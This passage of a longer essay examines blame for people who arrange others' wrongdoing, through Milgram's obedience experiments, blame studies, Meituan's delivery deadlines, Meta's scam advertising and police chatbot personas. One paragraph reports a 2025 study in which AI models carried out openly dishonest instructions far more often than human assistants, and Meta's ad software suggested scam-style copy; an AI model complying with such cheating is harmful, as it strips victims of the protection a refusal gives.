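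In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) reports the first result. Forty men aged between 20 and 50 volunteered for what they thought was a memory study. They included postal clerks, teachers, engineers and labourers, and each received $4.50, which he could keep whatever happened. Each man met a mild-mannered accountant of 47, who seemed to be another volunteer but worked for Milgram. The two drew slips of paper to decide who would be teacher and who learner. Both slips had "Teacher" written on them, so the real volunteer always got that role.

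The accountant, who played the learner, sat in the next room, strapped to a chair with an electrode on his wrist. The volunteer sat at a panel of 30 switches running from 15 to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and then "XXX". The volunteer had already felt a real 45-volt shock. He tested the learner on pairs of words and had to move up one switch for each wrong answer. The learner deliberately gave about three wrong answers for every right one. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts, and after that the volunteer heard nothing.

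A school biology teacher in a grey coat played the experimenter. When a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter asked him to continue, then told him that the experiment required it, then that it was absolutely essential, and finally that he had no other choice. If the volunteer still refused, the session ended.

Milgram had asked 14 Yale psychology students to predict how 100 Americans would behave. On average they expected about one of the 100 to reach the last switch. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 men did, and the other 14 stopped at 300 volts or later. Many of the men sweated, trembled or dug their fingernails into their flesh. Three had uncontrollable fits of laughter, one of them so violent that the session had to stop.

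### What Milgram knew when he carried on

Milgram later ran many more versions. Social Science Space's *Research Ethics* (2014) counts 23 kinds of experiment, each with 20 or 40 people. The share who obeyed to the end ranged from 0 to 92.5 per cent and averaged 43 per cent, so most participants disobeyed at some point. According to Scientific American, the share fell to 40 per cent when the volunteer sat in the same room as the learner. When the volunteer only helped with the procedure and someone else pressed the switch, almost everyone continued.

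Milgram could therefore foresee his results only roughly. A result of 26 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 50 to 78 per cent, so if he had repeated the first version with 40 new men, he could have expected about 20 to 31 of them to obey. He knew less about versions he had changed. But he could be nearly certain that some men would obey in most versions, and that some would be badly distressed. Like the firm with cash on a thousand desks, he could not say who would do it, but unlike the firm, he had reason to think that each man who walked in probably would.

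Milgram also did much more than provide an opportunity. He had an employee repeatedly tell the men that they must go on, which is procurement on Hill and colleagues' account. A police method that swayed 26 out of 40 ordinary men would clearly fail Justice Frankfurter's test.

It is harder to say whether Milgram aimed at the wrong. The first experiment did not depend on anyone obeying, since he would have had a publishable result even if all 40 men had walked out. But he wrote that the crux of the project was to vary the conditions and see how obedience changed, and he could not do that if nobody obeyed. In the later versions the men's obedience was closer to a means than to a side effect, which makes him harder to defend by the doctrine of double effect.

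### Did the volunteers think they were hurting anyone?

Nobody shocked the accountant, so he has no complaint. The obedient volunteers were like the men in Phoenix who set out to rob a house that did not exist. How much they were to blame depends on what they believed.

Milgram reported that nearly all the volunteers believed the shocks were real. When he asked them how painful the last few shocks had been, on a scale that went up to 14, the average answer was 13.42. Researchers who have since studied his archive disagree about this. The Australian writer Gina Perry and her colleagues argue that people obeyed largely because they realized the shocks were fake. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) describes an earlier analysis of 91 conversations that Milgram's staff recorded immediately after the sessions. Most of the obedient volunteers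 said they had continued because they believed the learner was not really being harmed.

Another team re-examined the same experiments and came to the opposite conclusion. They report in Scientific American that when Milgram revealed the truth and asked participants whether they had believed the shocks were real, an overwhelming majority said yes.

Both kinds of evidence are unreliable. A volunteer who has just pressed the last switch has a good reason to say he never believed the story, and one who wants to be helpful has a reason to say he did. Milgram offered a partial check in his 1974 book *Obedience to Authority*. In one version of the experiment, in which volunteers could hear the learner protesting, 58 per cent of those who said they had accepted the story obeyed to the end. That is slightly below the rate for everyone in that version, which suggests that doubt explains some of the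 obedience but not most of it.

The two teams may also be partly describing the same men. The experimenter told anyone who asked that the shocks were painful but would cause no permanent damage. A volunteer could believe he was hurting the learner and still trust Yale not to let him injure anyone. He would then be guilty, but of less than the label on the last switches implied.

Milgram thought that people who take orders hand their sense of responsibility to whoever gives the orders. Jarrett (2017), in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous*, describes a rival theory called engaged followership, on which people do bad things because they think they are serving a good cause, in this case science. That theory would change how we understand the volunteers' freedom, because it treats them as more like willing accomplices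 than instruments, and as open to persuasion about whether the cause was worth it.

### Baumrind's objection

The American psychologist Diana Baumrind published the best-known criticism of the experiments, *Some thoughts on ethics of research*, in 1964. She argued that volunteers have a right to expect some concern for their welfare from the psychologist, and that an experiment seldom has to harm them if the psychologist considers their interests when planning it. According to Macmillan's *The Aftereffects of Milgram's Study*, she thought it unethical to put people through so much stress, humiliation and loss of dignity.

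In Milgram's studies the wrongdoers have the strongest complaint, whereas in the cases of the burglar and the gunmakers the victims did. Milgram's volunteers came to help with research on memory, and many went home knowing that they would go on hurting a man who had stopped answering, something most people never have occasion to learn about themselves. Tadros suggests that choices affecting what others will be responsible for can be unfair. This fits these men well, because they had not agreed to a test of their character and could not have agreed to one without ruining the experiment.

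Milgram replied that he had not set out to cause stress and that his critics were really disturbed by his results. He also asked whether anyone would have objected if everyone had stopped at "slight shock". The first reply is a fair defence of the first experiment, though perhaps not a complete one. Scientific American mentions a pilot study in which the learner made no protest and almost every volunteer went to 450 volts. Milgram knew from this that people would press the switches readily, but not that they would continue after the learner pounded on the wall. The reply does not cover the later versions, because by then he had learned about the distress early enough to stop. In *Rosemond*, the Supreme Court similarly asked whether a man had learned about his companion's gun early enough to walk away.

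Milgram's second reply, quoted in a course published by the online learning company Alison, was that he had regarded all the volunteers from the start as "free to accept or to reject the dictates of authority". He meant this as a mark of respect for them, but as a defence of the experimenter it leaves open whether he was responsible too, which is the fault Welty finds in the Molinists. It also fits badly with his own theory. The more readily people hand over their sense of responsibility to a man in a grey coat, the less the person who supplies that man can rely on their free choice as a defence.

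Milgram's third reply was a survey, in which he sent the participants a report on the research and asked how they felt about having taken part. Discover's *Seven Things You Didn't Know About Stanley Milgram* gives the results as 43 per cent very glad, 40 per cent glad and 1.3 per cent sorry or very sorry, with little difference between those who had obeyed and those who had not. This is good evidence that few of them felt badly treated. But Milgram got the results only after the experiments, so they could not have been his reason for taking the risk, and the staff had already reassured obedient volunteers that their behaviour was normal. Milgram suspected that whatever had allowed people to press the switches also helped them feel relaxed about it.

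*Baumrind's Reflections on Her Landmark Ethical Analysis of Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2013) lists the objections she still held about fifty years later, including the deception used to get people's consent, the likelihood that some participants suffered lasting harm, and Milgram's comparison with the Holocaust. She also accused his research staff of destructive obedience. The biology teacher who played the experimenter kept ordering people to continue because Milgram had told him to, even though he knew that the learner was an actor and that only the volunteer was suffering.

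An arranger also has to look for less harmful ways of getting what he wants, and the psychologist Jerry Burger later found one. In the version with an audible learner, the learner first demands to be let out at 150 volts, and Burger stopped the procedure there. Miller, in *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)*, reports that Burger found a rate of obedience comparable to Milgram's while causing much less discomfort. Burger chose 150 volts after seeing in Milgram's data that most people who went past it continued to the end. His result therefore counts less against Milgram, although Milgram had those data before he finished his own experiments.

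### Shares of a hundred

Milgram also asked some participants who was responsible for the learner's being shocked against his will. He gave them a disc that they could divide into three slices, for the experimenter, themselves and the learner. In *Obedience to Authority* he reported these averages:

| | Experimenter | Themselves | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who refused | 39% | 48% | 13% |
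| Those who obeyed | 38% | 36% | 25% |

Volunteers who obeyed and those who refused assigned almost exactly the same share of the blame to the experimenter, who had given the orders. The obedient volunteers reduced their own share by blaming the learner, who had only volunteered and given wrong answers.

The volunteers answered after the session, so their answers don't establish that people who feel less responsible are more likely to obey. Milgram acknowledged that they might have adjusted their views to fit what they had done. People who have just hurt someone have a motive to think that the victim brought it on himself.

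The disc also gave a volunteer no way to show that he thought he and the experimenter were both fully to blame, because its slices always add up to 100 per cent. Compensation is a fixed total to be divided, but blame is not. Later psychologists have tested whether ordinary people treat blame as a fixed amount, using participants who only read about a wrong.

### When the arranger meant it to happen

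In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw asked whether people blame a wrongdoer less if someone else intended him to do the wrong. In their main story, a food shortage leads industrial workers to raid a village, steal from its farmers and kill innocent people. In one version, the government destroys farm machinery and burns food stores on purpose, hoping the workers will attack. In the other, it does so by mistake and is horrified by the result. The workers face the same hunger in both versions and know nothing about the government's intentions.

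Readers recruited online rated how much they agreed that the workers should be blamed, and how much they agreed that the government should be. In a second experiment, the government always plans an attack on a village called Shaki, and the workers attack either Shaki or another village, Nobi. The last experiment used four different stories.

| Comparison | Readers | Blame for the wrongdoer if the arranger intended this act | Blame for the wrongdoer if not | Size of difference |
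|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage on purpose or by mistake | 78 | 4.35 | 5.32 | d = 0.62 |
| Village the government planned, or another | 334 | 3.89 | 4.27 | d = 0.22 |
| Four stories, on purpose or by mistake | 300 | 4.20 | 5.15 | d ≈ 0.5 |

The last column shows the difference between the averages divided by how much individual answers varied. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Readers blamed the workers less when the government had meant them to attack, even though the workers' own situation and knowledge were the same.

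One explanation is that blame is a fixed amount, so the more readers blame the government, the less they blame the workers. The experiment with the two villages counts against this, because readers blamed the government about equally in both versions (6.05 and 6.01) but blamed the workers differently. Phillips and Shaw also gave the four stories to 189 readers and then to 405, and asked how wrongly the arranger had acted. Those answers did not account for the reduction in blame for the wrongdoer, though whether readers thought the arranger had *made* the wrongdoer act accounted for part of it. Yet when other readers rated how far the *situation* had caused the attack, their ratings were no higher for an intended shortage than for an accidental one. Phillips and Shaw conclude that readers saw the wrongdoer as controlled from a distance.

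The two-village comparison is the most carefully matched, and it shows the smallest effect. The statistical method used to identify the belief about control as the link also cannot prove that readers held this belief before they reached their verdict. They judged the workers before they were asked what had caused the attack, so they may have justified a verdict they had already reached by saying that the government made the workers act.

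Martin and Cushman (2016) found a similar effect in cases where no arranger intends harm. They compared two people who do the right thing but accidentally cause the same bad outcome. One chooses to do it and the other is forced to. People punished the first person more, although his intentions were good. Here too, lack of control seems to have made a person look like less of a cause.

People do not seem to blame the person who commits a wrong any less when the arranger wanted the harm but did not aim at that person's choice. Phillips and Shaw discuss a 2008 study by David Lagnado and Shelley Channon, in which a wife gives her sick husband an overdose and then calls an ambulance, and the ambulance centre deliberately ignores the call. People did not blame the centre less when the overdose was intentional. In that version, the wife wanted her husband dead, but she had not planned for anyone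 to ignore her call. By that reasoning, people would probably blame Pierce a little less for the drugstore burglary because Wilson wanted him to commit it, but would not blame a burglar less because the seller of his bolt cutters disliked the shopkeeper.

### Putting someone in between

In a 1981 study by Frank Fincham and Thomas Shultz, which Phillips and Shaw also discuss, observers blamed an earlier actor less if a later one had voluntarily done the harm. Ordinary people seem to agree to some extent with Hart and Honoré that a later free choice relieves earlier actors of responsibility.

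Neeru Paharia, Karim Kassam and colleagues (2009), in *Dirty work, clean hands*, tested whether a company gets less blame when it acts through another company. Participants read about a drug company with an unprofitable cancer drug that sold for $3 a pill. In one version, the company raises the price to $9. In the other, it sells the drug to a smaller company, which raises the price to $15. People who read only one version judged the first company more harshly when it raised the price itself, even though patients paid much less than when it sold the drug. People who read both versions side by side instead judged selling the drug to be worse.

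Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher ran an experiment with real money in *Shifting the blame* (2012). One player could divide 20 points equally among four people, or give himself and a second player 9 each and leave 1 each for the other two. He could also let the second player decide. Afterwards one of the other two could pay to take points away from anyone. When the second player made the unfair choice, those left with 1 point mostly punished him and largely spared the player who had delegated. Players delegated more often when punishment was possible, so some evidently expected to be spared.

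Phillips and Shaw note that in Paharia's experiments, and in a 2011 study by Lucas Coffman, a freely acting intermediary reduced the first person's blame even when the first person knew what the intermediary would do and had involved him for that reason. Ignorance can't explain the reduction in these cases, because the first person had foresight and something close to intention.

The intermediary can now be a machine. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die roll they reported. About 95 per cent were honest when reporting it themselves. Others had a program report for them, and some of these could only set it a goal between accuracy and profit. Fewer than one in five of that group asked for full honesty. They never had to tell the program to lie, which may have made it easier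 to want a dishonest result. When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, AI models carried out openly dishonest requests far more often than human assistants did.

Köbis and colleagues measured what arrangers do, not how much observers blame them. Their result is still troubling alongside the others. A program that rarely refuses to cheat gives the arranger the same distance from the wrong as a human assistant does, but removes the protection that a human's refusal gives the people who would lose by the cheating.

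### What these verdicts can settle

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes two views of such findings. One is that facts about how people judge cannot tell us what is right, because the fact that people think something does not imply that they ought to think it. The other is that psychology can show that some of our judgments are unreliable, just as finding a fault in an instrument would make us doubt its readings.

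The drug company experiment is a good case for the second view. If people judge the sale of the drug more leniently only when they do not see the alternative, they probably had not considered what the sale would do to patients. The comparison gave them more relevant information, so we have reason to trust the judgment they made with it. Anyone who relies on intuitions about indirect wrongdoing should present the cases together, as Welty does when he asks readers to compare his two guns.

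The results on the workers are harder to interpret. Some philosophers and scientists hold that a manipulator's intentions cannot affect the manipulated person's responsibility if he faces the same situation either way. If they are right, readers are mistaken to blame the workers less when the government planned the attack. But readers may also be responding to a real grievance that the workers would not have after an accident, because the government used them. If readers are asked only about blame, they can express this grievance only by lowering their blame rating. An experiment could separate blame from grievance by asking both how much blame the workers deserve and what the government owes them.

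Observers are also poor judges of how hard it is to refuse. Milgram asked psychiatrists as well as Yale students for predictions, and *The Perils of Obedience* reports that the psychiatrists expected about one person in a thousand to reach the highest shock. People who think that almost nobody would obey will see obedience as a sign of unusual wickedness, and will blame the volunteers for a weakness that most observers may share. The high rate of obedience shows that the pressure was greater than it looks from outside, and the person who applied it was in the best position to know that. But the high rate does not excuse anyone who obeyed, since 14 men refused and lost nothing by it.

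Jurors' intuitions about blame matter even when they are mistaken. Phillips and Shaw suggest that jurors may think a defendant more blameworthy if the police created the temptation by accident than if they meant him to commit the crime. Under the predisposition test, American federal jurors consider the defendant's state of mind, not the officers' aim. Jacobson's jury might have acquitted him because of what the postal inspectors wanted, but it convicted him after hearing about their twenty-six months of letters.

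## Delivery deadlines and scam advertising: systems that foresee the offence

Chinese food-delivery companies press millions of riders with a phone countdown set by software, whereas Milgram used a man in a grey coat to press his volunteers to continue. Riders who fall behind often speed, run red lights or ride against the traffic. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, uses software to estimate how likely an advertiser is to be a fraudster, and sells advertising to many whom the software rates as probable fraudsters. In both cases, people at the company can forecast thousands of offences without having asked anyone to commit one.

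### How a shortcut becomes a deadline

In September 2020 the Chinese magazine Renwu (2020) published a six-month investigation of the two biggest delivery platforms, Meituan and Ele.me, based partly on interviews with about 30 riders. The collective Chuang (2020) translated it into English. A former Meituan station manager told the magazine that the time limit for a three-kilometre delivery was 60 minutes in 2016, 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. The average delivery across the industry took ten minutes less in 2019 than in 2016.

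A part-time rider who arrived one minute late lost half his fee. A full-time rider's late orders lowered the rating of his whole station, and the platforms could drop the stations that ranked in the bottom tenth each year, so his supervisors also pressed him to be on time. One rider on the edge of Shanghai said he rode against the traffic on almost every order and saved about five minutes each time. Another estimated that if he obeyed every traffic law he would deliver half as many orders.

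Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, explained to Renwu how these shortcuts affected later deadlines. The platform uses records of how long each delivery takes to train the software that sets delivery times. When riders hurry to avoid penalties, their shorter times enter the records, and the software then sets shorter times for everyone. A record of a 35-minute trip does not by itself show that the rider spent part of it on the wrong side of the road.

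Suppose a trip takes 40 minutes if the rider obeys the law and 35 if he rides against traffic. Each month the platform sets the deadline at the previous month's average time.

| Month | Deadline (minutes) | Riders going against traffic | Average time | A law-abiding rider is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30% | 38.5 | on time |
| 2 | 38.5 | 60% | 37 | 1.5 minutes late |
| 3 | 37 | 80% | 36 | 3 minutes late |
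| 4 | 36 | 100% | 35 | 4 minutes late |
| 5 | 35 | 100% | 35 | 5 minutes late |

A rider who obeys the law still takes 40 minutes, but by the fifth month he is late every time. Nobody at the platform has made a new decision since the first month. The deadline stops falling at 35 minutes because riding against the traffic can save no more time. If riders also start running red lights and save another two minutes, it will fall to 33. The deadline settles at the time the trip takes with whatever lawbreaking has become normal.

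The real systems are more complicated than this loop, and a Meituan engineer told Renwu that the details were secret. The loop also doesn't explain every cut in delivery times. The former station manager remembered three notices from Meituan between 2016 and 2019 telling stations to speed up, so people at the company decided on at least some of the cuts. Some of the time was probably saved lawfully, too, since Meituan's engineers wrote in 2017 that better dispatching allowed four riders to do work that had previously needed five.

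### Accidents

According to Renwu, a delivery rider was hurt or killed in Shanghai every two and a half days in the first half of 2017. Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020) reports 117 accidents involving food riders and parcel couriers in the city in all of 2017, with 9 people dead and 134 injured. Caixin's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants’ Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) reports 325 accidents, 5 deaths and 324 injuries in the first half of 2019 alone, with Meituan and Ele.me riders each accounting for about a third.

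Accidents were therefore happening at more than five times the 2017 rate, while deaths had hardly increased. More riders on the road, or better recording of minor collisions, could explain part of the rise. Without a count of deliveries, the figures cannot show how many accidents the deadlines caused, though Sun Ping thought shrinking delivery times were the most important cause. Other people were hurt too. In February 2018 an Ele.me rider speeding to make up time hit a senior Shanghai emergency doctor, who died after a month in intensive care.

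### What the platforms changed

Meituan apologised the day after the article appeared. Caixin reported that the company promised riders eight more minutes per delivery, smaller penalties and extra time in dangerous weather. Ele.me gave customers a button to offer their rider five or ten more minutes, and critics complained that this made customers responsible for a problem the company had created. In the invented example, adding eight minutes permanently to every deadline would protect the law-abiding rider, because riding against the traffic saves only five. That would not protect a rider who waited a quarter of an hour for a lift in an office tower, as some in Renwu's article did.

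In July 2021 China's market regulator and six other agencies issued guidelines calling for more relaxed deadlines, pay above the minimum wage and insurance for riders. Two months later Meituan said it calculated four estimates for each delivery and used the longest. Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021) lists them: a machine-learning prediction, an allowance for local conditions such as traffic, the typical time for each stage of the delivery, and an allowance based mainly on distance. Using the longest protects riders when one estimate is much too short. But if the typical times come from trips on which riders broke the law, that estimate will be too short, and the rider has to rely on the others.

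Meituan's explanation also left out the routes. A rider in Guizhou showed Renwu a screenshot in which Meituan's navigation sent him against the traffic for nearly two kilometres. A video blogger who spent a few days as a rider found the app was giving her walking directions and calculating her time from them. Directing a rider along such a route goes further than setting a tight deadline, which only makes riding the wrong way tempting. On Hill and colleagues' account, it comes close to procuring the offence. Whoever chose the walking routes may not have thought about scooters, but that excuse became weaker once riders complained.

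In November 2021, riders told Seow and Zhang (2021) that they still felt they were risking their lives, and that the delivery clock kept running while restaurants cooked.

The rules have become much stricter since. Cooperativa's *China entrega nuevas normas a repartidores y reordena el trabajo en plataformas* (May 2026) described new requirements from the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet. Platforms must review their delivery times, log workers off after a certain number of hours and let workers' representatives help design the rules. Hema (盒马), an Alibaba grocery business, now states that its delivery software never aims for the shortest time.

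Meituan gave its own account in June 2026. According to 云飞 (2026), in *美团推进算法治理优化*, the company had replaced fines for lateness with a points system nationwide in 2025, and logged riders off after 12 hours of work. It also added the average wait at traffic lights to delivery times, and in 2025 it paid 70 million yuan in nearly 1.28 million rewards for obeying traffic rules, about 55 yuan each.

A more direct measure began in parts of Suzhou in late July 2026. The app there records how long a rider waits at red lights and adds that time to his deadline, according to Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026). In August, Meituan, Alibaba's Taobao Flash Shopping and JD promised to do the same in Beijing. Xinhua's *From deadlines to rest stops* (2026) reports that they also promised more time in severe weather, and that one Tianjin rider said he had already been given about 50 minutes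 in heavy rain instead of his usual 30.

When the clock stops at red lights, running them no longer helps a rider meet his deadline. He still saves time by riding against the traffic, and because the platforms pay by the order, he can earn more in a day if he runs the lights as well. 최 (2026) reports in *영화 '북경자전거'와 25년후 베이징 택배 기사* that the platforms also agreed to calculate delivery times from an average speed of 15 kilometres an hour instead of a top speed. A rider would then have 12 minutes to cover three kilometres, compared with four and a half at the 40 kilometres an hour that many riders' scooters could reach in 2020. This change would do more to break the loop, because one rider's shortcuts cannot shorten the next rider's deadline if the platforms keep to a fixed speed.

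Riders are still penalised for late deliveries, but they now lose points instead of money, according to City News Service's *Delivery Fines End at Meituan and Taobao, but Points Still Pressure Riders*. At Taobao, riders with low scores get worse orders, and at Meituan they can be suspended or required to take training.

### What Reuters found at Meta

On 6 November 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz published the first of several articles based on internal Meta documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints them. In late 2024 Meta's staff projected that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 per cent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. They estimated that users saw 15 billion scam advertisements a day with clear signs of fraud, and that these alone brought in about $7 billion a year.

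Meta's software calculates the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. The company banned an advertiser only if that probability was at least 95 per cent. It charged higher advertising prices to those below 95 per cent who still seemed likely to be fraudsters.

If the software rates 1,000 advertisers as exactly 90 per cent likely to be fraudsters, and its ratings are accurate, about 900 are. Meta bans none of them. The proportion is the same as in the worst case of the bolt-cutter shop, but Meta had a figure for each customer, while the shop's owner could only guess.

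If the only choices were to ban an advertiser or leave him alone, a threshold of 95 per cent would make sense only if wrongly banning an honest business were 19 times as bad as letting a fraudster continue. Charging suspected fraudsters more is a third choice, and it does some good, but staff expected the higher prices to offset part of the revenue Meta lost by selling fewer scam advertisements. The surcharge resembles the inflated rent in *Lauria*, which gave the landlord a stake in the crime. However, Meta says it meant to make suspected fraudsters less competitive in its advertising auctions, whereas the landlord was not trying to drive his tenant away.

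Horwitz also reported that people who clicked on scam advertisements were likely to see more of them, because Meta's software chooses advertisements to match each user's interests. Suppose, to simplify, that it shows whichever advertisement should earn the most, multiplying the bid for each click by the predicted chance of a click. A shoe shop and a fake investment scheme each bid $1 a click, but because of the surcharge the software counts the scheme's bid as only 50 cents. Four in every 1,000 users click on the shoes. Six in every 1,000 ordinary users click on the scheme, but among those who have clicked on a scam before, 20 in every 1,000 do.

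| Expected earnings per 1,000 views | Shoe shop | Scheme without surcharge | Scheme with surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | $4 | $6 | $3 |
| Users who clicked on a scam before | $4 | $20 | $10 |

With these invented figures, the surcharge protects ordinary users, who now see the shoes, but the people most likely to be taken in still see the scheme. A con artist would have to know that these people were easy to fool in order to pick them out, but the software can select them from their clicks alone.

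For one article, Horwitz tested the system by buying advertisements that promised a 10 per cent return every week. One version suggested by Meta's software included a question about whether readers were tired of living from one payday to the next and a promise of a steady weekly income from a "proven system". Horwitz declined it and ran his own version, and more than three dozen people replied.

### Meta's answer and the legal response

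Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the documents gave a selective picture. He called the 10 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but he did not supply a better one. He said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months, that the company had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025, and that scam reports had fallen and revenue had dropped slightly in tests of the surcharge. The fall in reports is encouraging, but it does not prove that scams fell. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of valid reports about fraudsters' messages, which may have discouraged people from reporting.

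Two US senators asked federal regulators to investigate, and the European Commission asked Meta how it handled scam advertising. In December 2025 the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta, alleging that it had "knowingly and intentionally" exposed users to fraud and profited from it. Stone said Meta strongly disagreed. Intent may be the hardest part of the allegation to prove.

### The rider and the fraudster

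Meta gives an audience to fraudsters who already intend to cheat people, whereas delivery deadlines lead new riders, who usually mean to obey the law, to choose to break it. Zhu Dahe, one of the riders in Renwu's article, carefully obeyed every traffic rule when he started work in Beijing. He lost pay for lateness every day and decided he was no good at the job. Later he learned to ride against the traffic with the others, and it stopped bothering him.

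American judges would call the fraudster predisposed, but Zhu was not. Zhu can therefore complain about what the platform did to him, as Jacobson could complain about the postal inspectors, whereas the fraudster has lost nothing by getting the audience he paid for. Zhu is still partly to blame. Another rider, Shi Shen, said that he would rather lose money than risk his life, and that he had never run a red light or ridden the wrong way in a year of deliveries. But Zhu was under real pressure, and a company that applies such pressure shares the blame in a way that a company serving a determined fraudster does not.

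This difference matters much less to the victims. A pedestrian with a broken leg and a pensioner with an empty bank account can both object that a company foresaw such harm and carried on. Meta's users may have the stronger claim, because Meta's software decides which advertisements each of them sees, while the pedestrian has never dealt with the delivery platform.

### Who foresaw it?

Delivery software predicts how long a trip will take, which a model can do without estimating the chance that the rider will break the law. Meta's fraud software predicts the offence itself and links each prediction to a particular account.

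People at the delivery companies foresaw the offences. A Meituan station manager told Renwu that he showed his 300 riders videos of scooter crashes, then told them he knew riding against the traffic was unavoidable and asked them to watch the road. The engineers who saw the delivery times may have known less about how riders achieved them. Sun Ping found that programmers thought of themselves as carrying out the platform's decisions, so a company could have all the relevant knowledge without any one person putting it together. That might have excused Meituan's senior managers for a while, but not after September 2020, when the problem became national news.

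The excuse that nobody knows which rider will offend is also getting weaker. According to 최, Meituan now has a digital assistant that can detect when riders are going the wrong way. The company could use it to leave those trips out of the records used to set delivery times. If Meituan detected the trips and kept them in the records anyway, it would be knowingly using the offence to shorten deadlines.

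### Did anyone intend it?

No manager in either company seems to have wanted a crime for its own sake, so the question is whether either company's plans needed one as a means. For a delivery platform, that depends on whether most riders can meet the deadline lawfully. If they can, the shortcuts are a side effect of hurrying them, but if they can't, the quick delivery the platform sells depends on the shortcuts, even if everyone at head office regrets them. Riders said they could not, but they had an interest in saying so, and the platforms hold the records that could settle the matter.

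Meta's managers decided how much fraud to tolerate, although the company's plan does not require fraud, since it would sell the same advertising space to honest businesses. They aimed to reduce the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1 per cent in 2024 to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025 and 5.8 per cent in 2027. Under a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not to take action that would cost more than 0.15 per cent of total revenue. That came to about $135 million over six months. At the previous year's rate, the most obvious scam advertisements would bring in about $3.5 billion in the same period. Stone said the 0.15 per cent figure came from a projection and was not a firm limit.

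Setting such a number is different from wanting anyone to lose their savings. It puts Meta closer to Girgis's getaway driver, who needs burglars to keep planning burglaries but may not care whether they succeed. The comparison is not exact, because Meta was also trying to have fewer fraudsters as customers. That effort might be enough to clear Meta under the test of purpose that cleared the American gunmakers.

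A manager who sets the threshold for removing advertisers at 95 per cent instead of 90, knowing how many advertisers fall between the two, has chosen roughly how many fraudsters will stay, though not any particular offence. The software may treat every advertiser alike, but choosing the circumstances in which others offend is not neutral, for a manager or for Molina's God.

### The companies' best defence

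Both companies can say they foresaw offences only across a group, not by any particular person. Meituan had 9.5 million riders in 2020, and the chance that any one trip would injure someone was tiny. This defence is strong for the bolt-cutter shop, which would have to turn away honest customers to prevent offences, but a delivery platform can simply lengthen its deadlines. A longer deadline helps careful riders as well as reckless ones, and its main drawback is that food arrives five minutes later.

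The defence is better for Meta, because banning everyone rated at 60 per cent would remove two honest advertisers for every three fraudsters. But Meta could check the identity of every advertiser without accusing anyone. Its staff estimated that it could introduce such checks in any country in less than six weeks, and that in tests the checks had cut scam advertisements by up to 29 per cent where the law required them.

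A company can also argue that the person who broke the law chose to do so freely. When a Meituan rider on his first day at work broke a pedestrian's leg, the head of his station said they had asked him to deliver food and had "never told him to run into anyone". That was true, and it would have been a reasonable answer if the rider had been drunk, but it is a poor one from anyone whose own rules punish riders for the minutes they lose by riding safely. Meta can more fairly say that its fraudsters needed no encouragement. Even so, its software helped them by looking for the people most likely to respond and offering to improve the advertisement.

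The companies' strongest argument is that doing better is costly. Meituan has pointed out that it created millions of jobs, and it told The Nation (*China's Delivery Drivers Rage Against the Algorithm*) that it provided safety training, compulsory insurance, smart scooters and headsets. None of the riders Renwu asked had received a headset. A platform that slowed down alone would also risk losing customers to faster rivals, and competition has been fierce enough for the regulator to propose limits on subsidies, according to The Standard's *China seeks to curb 'unfair' competition in food delivery sector* (2026). That risk gives a single company good reason to hesitate, but it also supports a rule that binds all of them, as China's recent rules do.

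Meta's staff put the cost of checking every advertiser at about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8 per cent of revenue, which would have been nearly $8 billion in 2024. Stone said checks were "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other measures. Fraudsters can forge documents, and some honest small businesses would give up. But competition is a weaker excuse here than in food delivery, since Google had already verified more than 90 per cent of its advertisers. Much of the revenue Meta would lose comes from fraudsters, and a company can hardly expect the victims of fraud to bear that cost.

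In 2024 Taiwan's regulators required platforms to verify all advertisers and threatened Meta with a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Meta complied after its staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan. Taiwan's digital ministry says that investment-scam advertisements fell by 96 per cent, though it had also introduced other measures, including its own software for scanning advertisements. But Meta's software showed the blocked advertisements more often to users in other countries. Meta's staff noted that this recovered much of the revenue and moved the harm abroad.

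## Police AI personas: software that offers the opportunity

In 2013 the Dutch branch of Terre des Hommes, a children's charity, used a computer-generated girl called Sweetie to find men who paid to watch children being abused on webcam. She appeared in video chat rooms as a ten-year-old from the Philippines, while researchers in Amsterdam controlled her and typed her messages. More than 20,000 people approached her in ten weeks, and the researchers identified 1,000 men in 71 countries who had offered her money. The charity said that its staff had waited for the men to make these offers. It passed the men's details to the police, and an Australian court convicted one of them in 2014.

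A small team cannot talk to 20,000 people for long, so Terre des Hommes then developed Sweetie 2.0, a program meant to chat without a human operator. Lawyers at Leiden and Tilburg universities studied whether police could use it. One difficulty was that many laws on sexual offences against children required an actual child, so in some countries a man who made an offer to a program had committed no offence, or at most an attempt. The Netherlands dealt with this in 2019 by extending its grooming law to virtual children. The other difficulty was entrapment, which depends on what the program says and to whom.

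### What police are using

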